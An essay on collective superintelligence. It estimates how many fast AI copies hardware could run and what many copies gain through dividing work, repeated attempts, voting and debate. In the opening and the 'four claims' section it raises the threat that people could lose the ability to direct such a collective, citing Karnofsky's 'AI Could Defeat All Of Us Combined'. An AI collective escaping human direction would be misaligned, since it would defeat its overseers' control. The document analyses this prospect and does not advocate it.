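# Collective superintelligence from many fast copies of AI, and human dependence on it

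## What is claimed, and what has to be checked

A collective superintelligence is a hypothetical system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or group across very general domains. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is still the source of much of the subject's vocabulary. Companies and scientific fields are familiar examples of collective intelligence. The proposed superintelligent version would consist of thousands or millions of copies of one AI model, running at once and each working faster than a person. Some authors expect such a collective to outperform all human experts together, even if no single copy is better than the best of them. If so, people could come to depend on it for most of their science, engineering and planning, and it is not obvious that they could still direct it.

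### Models, copies and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its unit of text is the token, about three quarters of an English word. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next token well. Further training rewards it for giving useful answers and finishing tasks. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. To use the model, a computer loads the weights and takes in some text, then repeatedly computes a likely next token and adds it to the text.

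Each such running process is called a copy, or instance. The same weights can support as many copies as the hardware can hold. Each copy processes its own text, so one can draft a contract while another looks for a bug. An agent is a copy with a goal and tools. It writes a command, another program runs it, and the result comes back as more tokens. The agent then continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps, without a person intervening between them.

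Everything that makes up an agent at a given moment is therefore data: its weights, plus the text and files it has accumulated while working. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) derive from this a list of advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and that grow with computing power. An agent can be copied without loss, including its memory. If an agent has spent two days learning a firm's accounts, its operator can save its whole state and start fifty agents from it, each with everything the first one learned. The operator can also halt them all, keep them on a disk for a year and resume them, or move them to better hardware, since the same program runs on any sufficiently powerful computer.

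More computing power can also speed up a copy's thinking, either by shortening each step or by letting the copy explore many lines of reasoning at once, though the returns may diminish. Models already process several books in seconds and have memorized large parts of the internet.

AI copies differ most from people in how they learn. A medical school has to teach each student separately, but a developer can train a model's weights once, and every copy that starts from the new weights has the skill. The developer can also combine what different copies of the same model learn, by taking a set of small corrections to the weights (a gradient update) from each copy's experience, averaging them, and applying the result to all the copies.

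While the weights stay fixed, a lesson from one copy's job reaches the other copies only if someone passes on its notes or trains the model again. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough for learning to make decisions, because watching a choice differs from making it and seeing what follows. They also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that the narrow channel through which people communicate is partly a strength, because people can say so little of what they think that they have to form compact models of the world and of each other. A machine with a wide channel may not have to do the same. Training on human text does seem to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

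### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could stand far above the human level. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest case is an emulation, a simulation of a whole brain on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes from the book, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it gets through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The world around it does not speed up. Bostrom has the slower of these two minds watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A real cup falls for about half a second, which makes it nearer an hour and a half. There is still time for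 the nap.)

A collective superintelligence improves when it gains members or when its members divide the work better, and it is strongest on work that splits into parts that can be done in parallel. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals.

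AISafety.info, a website with introductory articles on AI risk, gives examples that distinguish the three. A company can work out all the components of a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once, which no single employee could do. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, because that requires speed. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because that required thinking of Einstein's quality.

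*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at any task, because it need not split the task and loses nothing to communication. For example, someone who thinks ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at ordinary speed would find it only a little sooner than one. A group might do better if its members bring different knowledge and approaches to a problem, though one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

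Bostrom also thinks that each of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so they could ultimately achieve the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly. For example, a collective of ordinary minds that cannot match Einstein might still build a model that can match him.

### Why a large company falls short

Large companies are closer to the collective form of superintelligence than to either of the others, but Bostrom does not count them as superintelligent. His reasons have changed slightly. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. This excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a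 real-time conversation with the scientific community. In his 2014 book, he allows for collectives but sets the threshold far above any group of the early twenty-first century. That threshold is relative, and Bostrom notes that present-day humanity comes close to superintelligence when measured against a Pleistocene baseline.

A more useful reason is that only some kinds of work can be divided among many people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts aircraft design with board games. Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than any that one Boeing engineer could design, because many people can share the work. Choosing a move in Go can't be divided that way, so a company the size of Microsoft would have played hardly better in 2010 than its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat the rest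 of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet. Arbital places corporate strategy nearer to Go than to aircraft design, and judges that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Hiring more people also doesn't make a company think faster.

Copies of an AI would escape some of this. Arbital compares the company with a hypothetical AI that does serial work (steps that must wait for earlier steps) much faster than people. This AI can add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and it can grow one big mind, whereas a company has many small ones that must explain things to each other. For actual AI models, perfect cooperation is an assumption, and agents that exchange written messages face much the same verbal barrier as employees, though they communicate faster. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect AI agents to communicate fast enough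 that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove layers of hierarchy that human organizations need.

### The country of geniuses, and a higher bar

The best-known picture of an AI collective is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, first gave the definition behind it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated it word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Fortune (2026) described the newer essay as an appeal to US policymakers and industry to wake up.

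The definition first requires the model to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Some of this has begun to come true. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also list the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

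The model Amodei describes has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet, and it uses them more skillfully than the most capable people. It works autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

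The computers that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, a number that Amodei says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular kinds of work. In January 2026 he thought this might be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further.

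The figures are loose. Later in the same essay, Amodei uses a national security analogy in which the population is 50 million and the speed advantage is first "hundreds of times" and then ten actions to one. Each of his copies already surpasses the best people, which matters more for the question of collectives, because millions of them would be formidable even if they never spoke to one another. His scenario combines quality, speed and number, so it doesn't show how much speed and number would achieve without quality.

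Genewein and colleagues pose that question more directly. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything people do, and it may consist of millions of copies. The groups they have in mind are tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation. The system has to outperform such groups reliably and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which means doing a research field's decade of work in a year or less.

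The experts in this contest have only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. The fixed date keeps the target from moving as better tools make people more capable. Without it, the experts could, in the extreme case, meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then handing it the problem. Bostrom's comparison with present-day groups fixed the target only loosely.

Amodei's country has more than enough members to meet this definition, and its speed covers the factor of ten. But he specifies only that the copies collaborate as people do, so whether a million of them would amount to a well-coordinated research field remains to be tested. Genewein and colleagues start from much weaker members. They note that running more copies of a system does not make the individual model smarter, but they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running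 orders of magnitude faster than today, would not be a step up to superintelligence. Their view is closer to an intuition than to an argument. Human groups seem to gain both from working in parallel and from the variety of their members, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question how far copies of one model can supply that variety.

They also considered and rejected a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent only if adding a large group of people barely changes its performance. This bar could be much higher, because people working with AI may still improve the results long after AI has overtaken people working without it. They also thought the name was misleading, since someone would still have to use the system to make things that people find worthwhile. But the rejected definition is more informative about human dependence,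 because a collective could outperform every group of experts and still do better with experts' help than without it.

### Four claims in one scenario

The scenario of a superintelligent collective runs together four claims:

1. Very many fast copies of a capable model can run at once.
2. Together they achieve far more than one copy does.
3. The collective would dominate intellectual work and leave people little to add.
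4. People would lose the ability to direct it.

Each can be true while the next is false, and the sections that follow take them in this order.

Running many copies of an AI at once is mostly a matter of having enough chips, electricity and money, but being able to run them doesn't show how much they can achieve together. A million copies with the same weights may all give the same wrong answer to a question, in which case the extra copies add nothing. Or each step of a task may need the result of the previous step, so that one copy works while the others wait.

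A collective can also far surpass its members at some tasks without dominating intellectual work as a whole. Boeing is superhuman at designing aircraft but, if Arbital is right about companies, unremarkable at strategy. Copies of an AI might be just as uneven. They might be far ahead on problems that split into pieces and have answers a computer can check, but much less so when someone has to judge which problem is worth solving or when finding the answer requires laboratory experiments.

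Even if the collective did dominate, who controls it would be a separate question, since a firm's owners can direct engineers whose work they could not do themselves. Amodei allows that the motives of his geniuses could lie anywhere between complete obedience and something strange and alien, and he rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. People may also hand over decisions to a system only because it is cheap and quick, long before it is better than they are, so a collective that turned out to be mediocre at research could still be unsafe to rely on.

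## Estimating how many copies could run, and how fast

The number of copies that a stock of chips can run comes from one division. A chip performs a certain number of arithmetic operations per second, and a copy that writes at a given speed uses up some of them:

*copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)*

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, every weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, which is where the 2 comes from. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only these active parameters count. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token.

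Suppose a developer has a million chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips that run a model spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose only 10% of that rating is usable, which leaves 10²⁰ operations per second in total. If the model has 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters, uses two operations per parameter for each token, and writes 40 tokens per second, one copy needs 2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 40 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per second. The chips could then run 6.25 million copies at once.

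These inputs are round but realistic. The rating is about that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now used as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a single Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. The world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) assumed a usable fraction of 5% to 30% and guessed that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters.

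Changing any input changes the estimate proportionally. A usable fraction of 5% gives 3 million copies, and 30% gives 19 million. The million chips could run about 600,000 copies of a model with ten times as many active parameters, or 39 million copies of one the size of Kimi K2.6. Combining the two assumptions that lower the estimate gives about 300,000 copies, and combining the two that raise it gives more than 100 million, so an estimate is of little use unless it states its inputs.

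### Memory, long contexts and hidden reasoning

The 10% in the example summarizes many engineering details. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through them for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once (prefill), which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then writes its output one token at a time (decoding), and the rack has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one copy's token takes a tiny fraction of that time, so the arithmetic units sit idle for the rest.

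Operators get around this by batching, which means the rack runs many copies side by side and uses each fetched weight for all of them. But each copy has its own cache of intermediate results for the text it has already read and written, and the rack must also read that cache for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 265 megabytes at 8,500 tokens and grows to about 4 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. This growth matters because agents accumulate long texts, such as source files, error messages and their own notes.

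Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second a model could generate using all of the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million in total. The estimate is 20 billion if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With the same chips and model, it falls to 6 billion for 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million for 128,000. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users accept. At that speed, the three totals would support at most 570 million, 170 million and 14 million simultaneous copies.

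The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for many agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn in which the model reads everything afresh, but an agent goes back and forth with its tools and can keep its cache between turns. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of long coding sessions in which more than 95% of the text was already in the cache. It also reports that long, many-turn agent jobs now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services, so these cases matter most. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that agent jobs differ substantially in how much memory and bandwidth they need per unit of arithmetic, so no single usable fraction will fit all of them.

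Hidden reasoning also lowers the number of copies that can run. Many models write out working steps before they answer, and although the user usually doesn't see them, a hidden token takes as much computation to produce as a visible one. If a copy generates 40 tokens per second and writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, the answer averages only 4 tokens per second. An operator who wants answers at 40 tokens per second needs ten times the hardware per copy. The reasoning also lengthens the text that each copy has to keep in memory.

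### Speed against number

In the formula, halving the speed at which each copy writes doubles the number that can run. The tradeoff is not one for one in Epoch AI's account of the rack. The table applies Epoch AI's idealized equations, which leave out real-world losses, to requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Copies on one rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
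|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

Running a hundred copies slows each one by only about 5%, because the rack has to fetch the weights however many copies it runs. At about 870 copies the arithmetic units are fully busy, and each extra copy then slows the others. Raising each copy's speed by about half, from 770 to 1,150 tokens per second, cuts the number of copies the rack can run from 870 to one. With 25,000 tokens of input, the arithmetic units are fully busy at about 130 copies.

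Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its equations to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone would limit a copy to 200 steps per second. Operators can get several tokens from one step by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

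An estimate of how many copies could run must therefore include their speed. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded coding sessions on AI hardware and reports how many agents a system can run per megawatt while keeping each above a set speed.

The economist Robin Hanson worked through the same choice for brain emulations, which he calls ems, in *The Age of Em* (2016). A brain's many small parts work in parallel, so an operator can speed up an em by giving each processor a smaller piece of the brain to simulate. Over a wide range of speeds, the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a thousand ems at human speed cost about as much as one em at a thousand times human speed. Beyond that range, cost rises faster than speed. Hanson guessed that typical ems would run about a thousand times faster than people.

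When one fast em costs the same as several slower ones, the choice depends on other factors. The fast em is better at serial work, but it experiences longer communication delays over the same distance. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, a short enough delay for a conversation. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience the same delay over 30 kilometres, and one running at a million times human speed would experience it over 30 metres. Hanson concluded that fast ems who work together would have to be housed close together, in dense cities of hardware, and would deal mostly with ems of their own speed.

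Language models can't be sped up nearly as much as Hanson's ems. The cheap range in the table ends at 770 tokens per second, about twenty times the speed at which companies usually serve their models. Each token depends on the one before it, so adding chips speeds up a single stream only until the delays between chips become the limit. On this kind of hardware, a developer can run a great many copies at moderate speed, but none close to the 10,000 times human speed of Bostrom's emulation.

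### Why the training hardware can run so many

Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made the best-known early estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He drew on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much computation such training would take. Round numbers reproduce the result. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, the same amount of computation could run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

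Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of an existing model, GPT-4, could run on the hardware that trained it. The LessWrong essay *Counting AGIs* goes through his calculation. He assumed that OpenAI had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 over 115 days, so its hardware performed 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. He estimated that the model had 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and so needed 10¹² operations per token. The hardware could therefore generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

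The number is so large because training processes so much text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the weights. Running the model takes only two, so the computation used to train on one token could generate three. Davidson's figures imply that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 115 days, so the same hardware could generate 30 trillion in the next 115 days. The model's size cancels out, so the result depends on how much text the model was trained on and how quickly. For GPT-5, Davidson assumed ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Each token then takes ten times as much computation to generate, but the training hardware is a hundred times as large, so the number of copies rises tenfold, to 3 million.

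A compute overhang is hardware that is ready to run a large population of AIs as soon as somebody trains one. It could let an AI workforce appear within days of the end of training, whereas a human workforce grows over decades. *Counting AGIs* projects a largest training run of about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations for 2027. If that run took 100 days, the hardware would average 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That would be enough to run 28 million copies of the model in the example above if decoding used the chips as efficiently as training does, or 7 million if it used them a quarter as efficiently. Both figures support Amodei's claim that the training hardware of about 2027 could run "millions" of copies.

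It supports him if the model costs no more per token than the one in the example. The argument also assumes that the trained model performs at human level at the ordinary price per token, without much extra computation for each task. If the first system to reach that level needs very long reasoning, or hundreds of attempts from which the best is picked, the same hardware will run far fewer copies. *Counting AGIs* argues more generally that if the first human-level AI is expensive enough to run, the world would look virtually unchanged just after it arrives.

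Developers also keep training after they finish a model. *Counting AGIs* cites Epoch AI research which found that the best split of computing power between training and running models is about half and half, and that OpenAI seems to have kept close to it. On that basis, a developer that stopped all training when it reached human-level AI could run twice as many copies as the training hardware alone allows. But it might prefer to keep training, if only to make the model cheaper to run.

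### How fast the inputs are growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They mention some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

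These figures measure arithmetic capacity, but the racks above already had arithmetic to spare while decoding. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore also rates chips by their memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more in moving data, which agents with long texts need, than in arithmetic.

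*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run in the near future. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate the number of GB300-class chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions of agents with the most capable models of October 2026, or about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because each chip can run more agents with that model. If data centers are built late, the number of agents could reach these levels later.

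Better algorithms add to this by getting more out of the same chips. Genewein and colleagues combine hardware and algorithms into one growth rate for effective compute. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computation as the year before for the same result. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold per year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy running today there could be ten billion, more than the number of people alive.

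Spending is the least reliable of the three factors because it can't grow 2.5-fold per year for long. Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate the case without spending growth, where the cost of a given job still falls about fourfold per year. A job that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

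Even the current rate may be lower than tenfold. The first two factors used by Genewein and colleagues imply that the world's computing power grows 3.75-fold per year, but Li measured 2.6-fold. Combined with the same threefold gain from algorithms, Li's figure gives about eightfold growth per year. Starting from Li's figure for agents instead gives nearly fourteenfold. Genewein and colleagues say the true rate could be much higher or lower, and they consider tenfold to be at the low end of published estimates.

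The larger assumption is that people will keep running the same model. Tenfold growth means ten times as many copies of a model as good as today's, but developers have so far used much of their growing budgets to build bigger models. Genewein and colleagues concede that more advanced AI may need much more computation per copy, and that developers may put new capacity into research or simulations. In cyber-defence and other contests where each side needs the best model available, falling costs could lead both sides to use more computation.

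### Ten to a hundred times human speed

Amodei supports his figure of 10 to 100 times human speed in a footnote, which *Counting AGIs* reproduces, by estimating that an AI system of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. For a page of 500 words, that is a writing speed of about 33 tokens per second. In spot checks in the spring of 2026, Epoch AI found about 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so writing speed had hardly changed. Amodei had noted in 2024 that larger models slow AI systems down, better chips speed them up, and the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

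Whether this is ten times human speed depends on what the human is doing. People speak at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, so the three models write 9 to 18 times as fast as a person talks. They write 34 to 67 times as fast as a person who types 40 words per minute, or about 0.9 tokens per second. Most people read silently at around 240 words per minute, and Amodei's figure of a page in two seconds is about 60 times as fast. These ratios all roughly fit his range. But Denain and colleagues estimate that humans think at about 380 words per minute, and the models are only 4 to 7 times as fast as that.

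Even that comparison treats a token of model output as equal to a token of human thought. Denain and colleagues looked at software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. A copy that writes them one after another at 40 tokens per second needs between 42 minutes and 7 hours. So a model that writes twelve times as fast as a person speaks may finish slightly sooner than the person, or take several times as long. Translating a text, by contrast, takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a person would need in thinking time.

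Tokens per second is a poor measure of thought for other reasons too. A token from a model with 300 billion active parameters takes six times as much computation as one from a model with 50 billion, but tokens per second doesn't reflect this difference. A developer can also make a model finish sooner without raising its token rate, by training it to reason more briefly. And an agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to run. It is more useful to compare how long an AI and a person take to get from assignment to finished work. On current evidence, the AI's speed advantage ranges from very large to none, depending on the task.

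### How such counts go wrong

The easiest mistake is to use the hardware's peak rating, which overstates the number of copies. The GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak rating of about 4 × 10²² operations per second. Putting that figure into the formula, with Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, gives 19 billion copies, or more than two for every person alive. Epoch AI's detailed estimate for the same chips was at most 570 million copies with short texts and 14 million with long ones. Part of the gap comes from lost efficiency. Much of the rest comes from reading, because a copy with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output processes nine tokens for each one it writes, and the simple formula counts only the tokens it writes.

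Other estimates treat every chip as available to the new workforce. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2025 and used about 44% of them to run models and the rest for training and experiments. The chips running models were already serving customers, who sent ChatGPT around 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold per year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model grows only about 3.4-fold. In 2026, Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours. A company that wants to put a million copies on one research problem has to take chips away from paying customers or from its own next model. It may well decide to do so, but an estimate should account for the work those chips would otherwise do.

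People also tend to count one stream of tokens as one worker. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens per day, equivalent to 5.5 million streams at 40 tokens per second. They converted that output into a number of workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. On the METR tasks, GPT-5 uses between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day of human work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by a guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

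Working hours widen the spread further. Li and Bye note that agents can run through nights and weekends, so their 1.9 billion cheaper agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. This comparison covers only hours, and they say the quality of the work varies. Denain and colleagues limit their figure of 7 million more strictly, to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and there were many it could not do with any amount of computing power.

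## Testing how much many copies achieve beyond one

Ten times as many copies rarely get ten times as much done. How much the extra copies add depends on whether they divide the work, each attempt the whole problem, or each judge a proposed answer and vote. Each method can be described by a simple formula that shows where adding copies stops helping.

### Dividing the work

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup when N workers share a task of which a fraction S is serial work:

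*speedup = 1 ÷ (S + (1 − S) ÷ N)*

Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial steps, which have to wait for earlier results. A hundred copies can finish the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, so the project takes about 6 hours, a speedup of 17. A million copies can finish that work in a third of a second, but the project still takes 5 hours, so adding copies can never speed it up more than 20 times. Faster copies also shorten the serial steps, so once a few hundred copies are working on such a project, making them faster helps more than adding more of them.

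The law leaves out the time it takes to hand out the parts and combine the results, so real teams do worse than it predicts. It also reduces the serial work to a single number, whereas a real project is a network of steps, some of which can't start until others finish. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents on such networks, with a coordinator that starts new agents on whatever steps are ready. It scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best finished step. If the most valuable result lies at the end of a long chain of steps, extra agents can raise the first score a lot without raising the second any sooner.

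### Trying many times

Models normally pick each token partly at random, so copies with the same weights and instructions still take different paths through a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If a single attempt at a problem works 0.1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 independent attempts will work. A collective can therefore solve problems that its members almost always fail to solve individually.

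Someone or something still has to recognize the right answer. A program that checks formal proofs does this almost perfectly. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If about 3 of 3,000 attempts are right, the checker also accepts about 30 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a one in eleven chance of being right. More attempts don't improve that chance. For a business plan or a new scientific theory, there may be no better checker than the copies' own judgment.

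The formula also gives a zero chance of success when p is zero, so even a million copies will fail if none of them ever thinks of the necessary idea. When p is small but positive, extra copies help, but the number needed can grow quickly. If each step up in difficulty makes success ten times less likely, each step requires ten times as many copies, and a million copies get only six steps further than one.

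### Pooling judgments

When no checker exists, the copies can vote. If each copy is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each copy is right only 40% of the time.

Errors of copies are not independent, because the copies share their weights and training. Statisticians express the effect of a correlation ρ between any two judgments as an effective number of independent votes:

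*effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

If the copies' errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.1, averaging the answers of 10,000 copies is about as accurate as averaging those of ten independent copies. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from copy to copy but not the errors they share, so the effective number of independent copies never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however many are added.

| Copies | Speedup with 5% serial work | Chance of success at 0.1% per attempt | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.1 |
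|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 63% | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 99.995% | 10.0 |

In these examples, copies beyond the first hundred help mainly by making more attempts at the same problem. Very large collectives should therefore do best on hard problems whose answers are easy to check. They also do well when there are many separate problems. For example, a million copies could prepare a million tax returns without running into any of these limits.

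Taking a majority vote among a few runs improves accuracy. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalyzed results by Choi and colleagues for 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single run got 67.0% of the answers right on average, and a majority vote of five runs got 74.7%.

### What copies gain by talking

In the same experiments, five agents that read each other's answers and then answered again got 71.5% right, which was better than the single run but worse than the vote. The debate began with the same five answers that the vote used, so discussing them used extra tokens and lowered accuracy.

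A simple model from the same paper shows how this can happen. In each round of discussion, some mistaken agents switch to the right answer and some correct agents switch to a wrong one. Suppose 30% of mistaken agents and 10% of correct agents switch each round. A group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60% after one round, but a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%, and with more rounds both approach 75%. The model assumes these rates stay the same however many agents already agree, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

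Information theory sets a more general limit. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a team with one agent that has all of the team's material. The members' messages to each other summarize that material, and a summary can't contain more information about the answer than its source. The single agent could write the same summary for itself, so with ideal reasoning it does at least as well as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents receive the same prompt, no discussion can add information about the answer.

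Discussion can add information when the agents hold different evidence, even if no piece of that evidence is useful alone. For example, three agents each receive a random digit, 0 or 1, and must work out whether the sum is odd. If only two of them share their digits, they still know nothing about the answer, but if all three do, they know it.

These results assume an agent that misses nothing it reads. Real models lose track of details in long texts and often do better when they spend more computation on the same evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), models could not yet use as many tokens within one context as a group of agents can use across several. So a team may beat one agent in practice, even though an ideal agent would do as well alone.

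Debate also uses many tokens when every agent reads every other agent's answers. If the prompt and each answer are equally long, and agents read only the latest answers of the others, then by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts. Two rounds among a hundred agents use the same number of tokens as 5,150 attempts. Nearly all of those tokens go to reading, because the number of answers to read grows with the square of the number of agents.

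Even when agents have different evidence, they have trouble using it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) uses the hidden profile, a classic test from social psychology. Four agents have to choose an option. The evidence they all share points to the wrong one, and only some of them, or just one, know the facts that would correct it. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that after discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 were the exception. They were right about 85% of the time, which suggests that teams of copies don't inevitably fail this way, though Azhar and Warren don't know why Mythos 5 did better.

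### Ways of organizing copies

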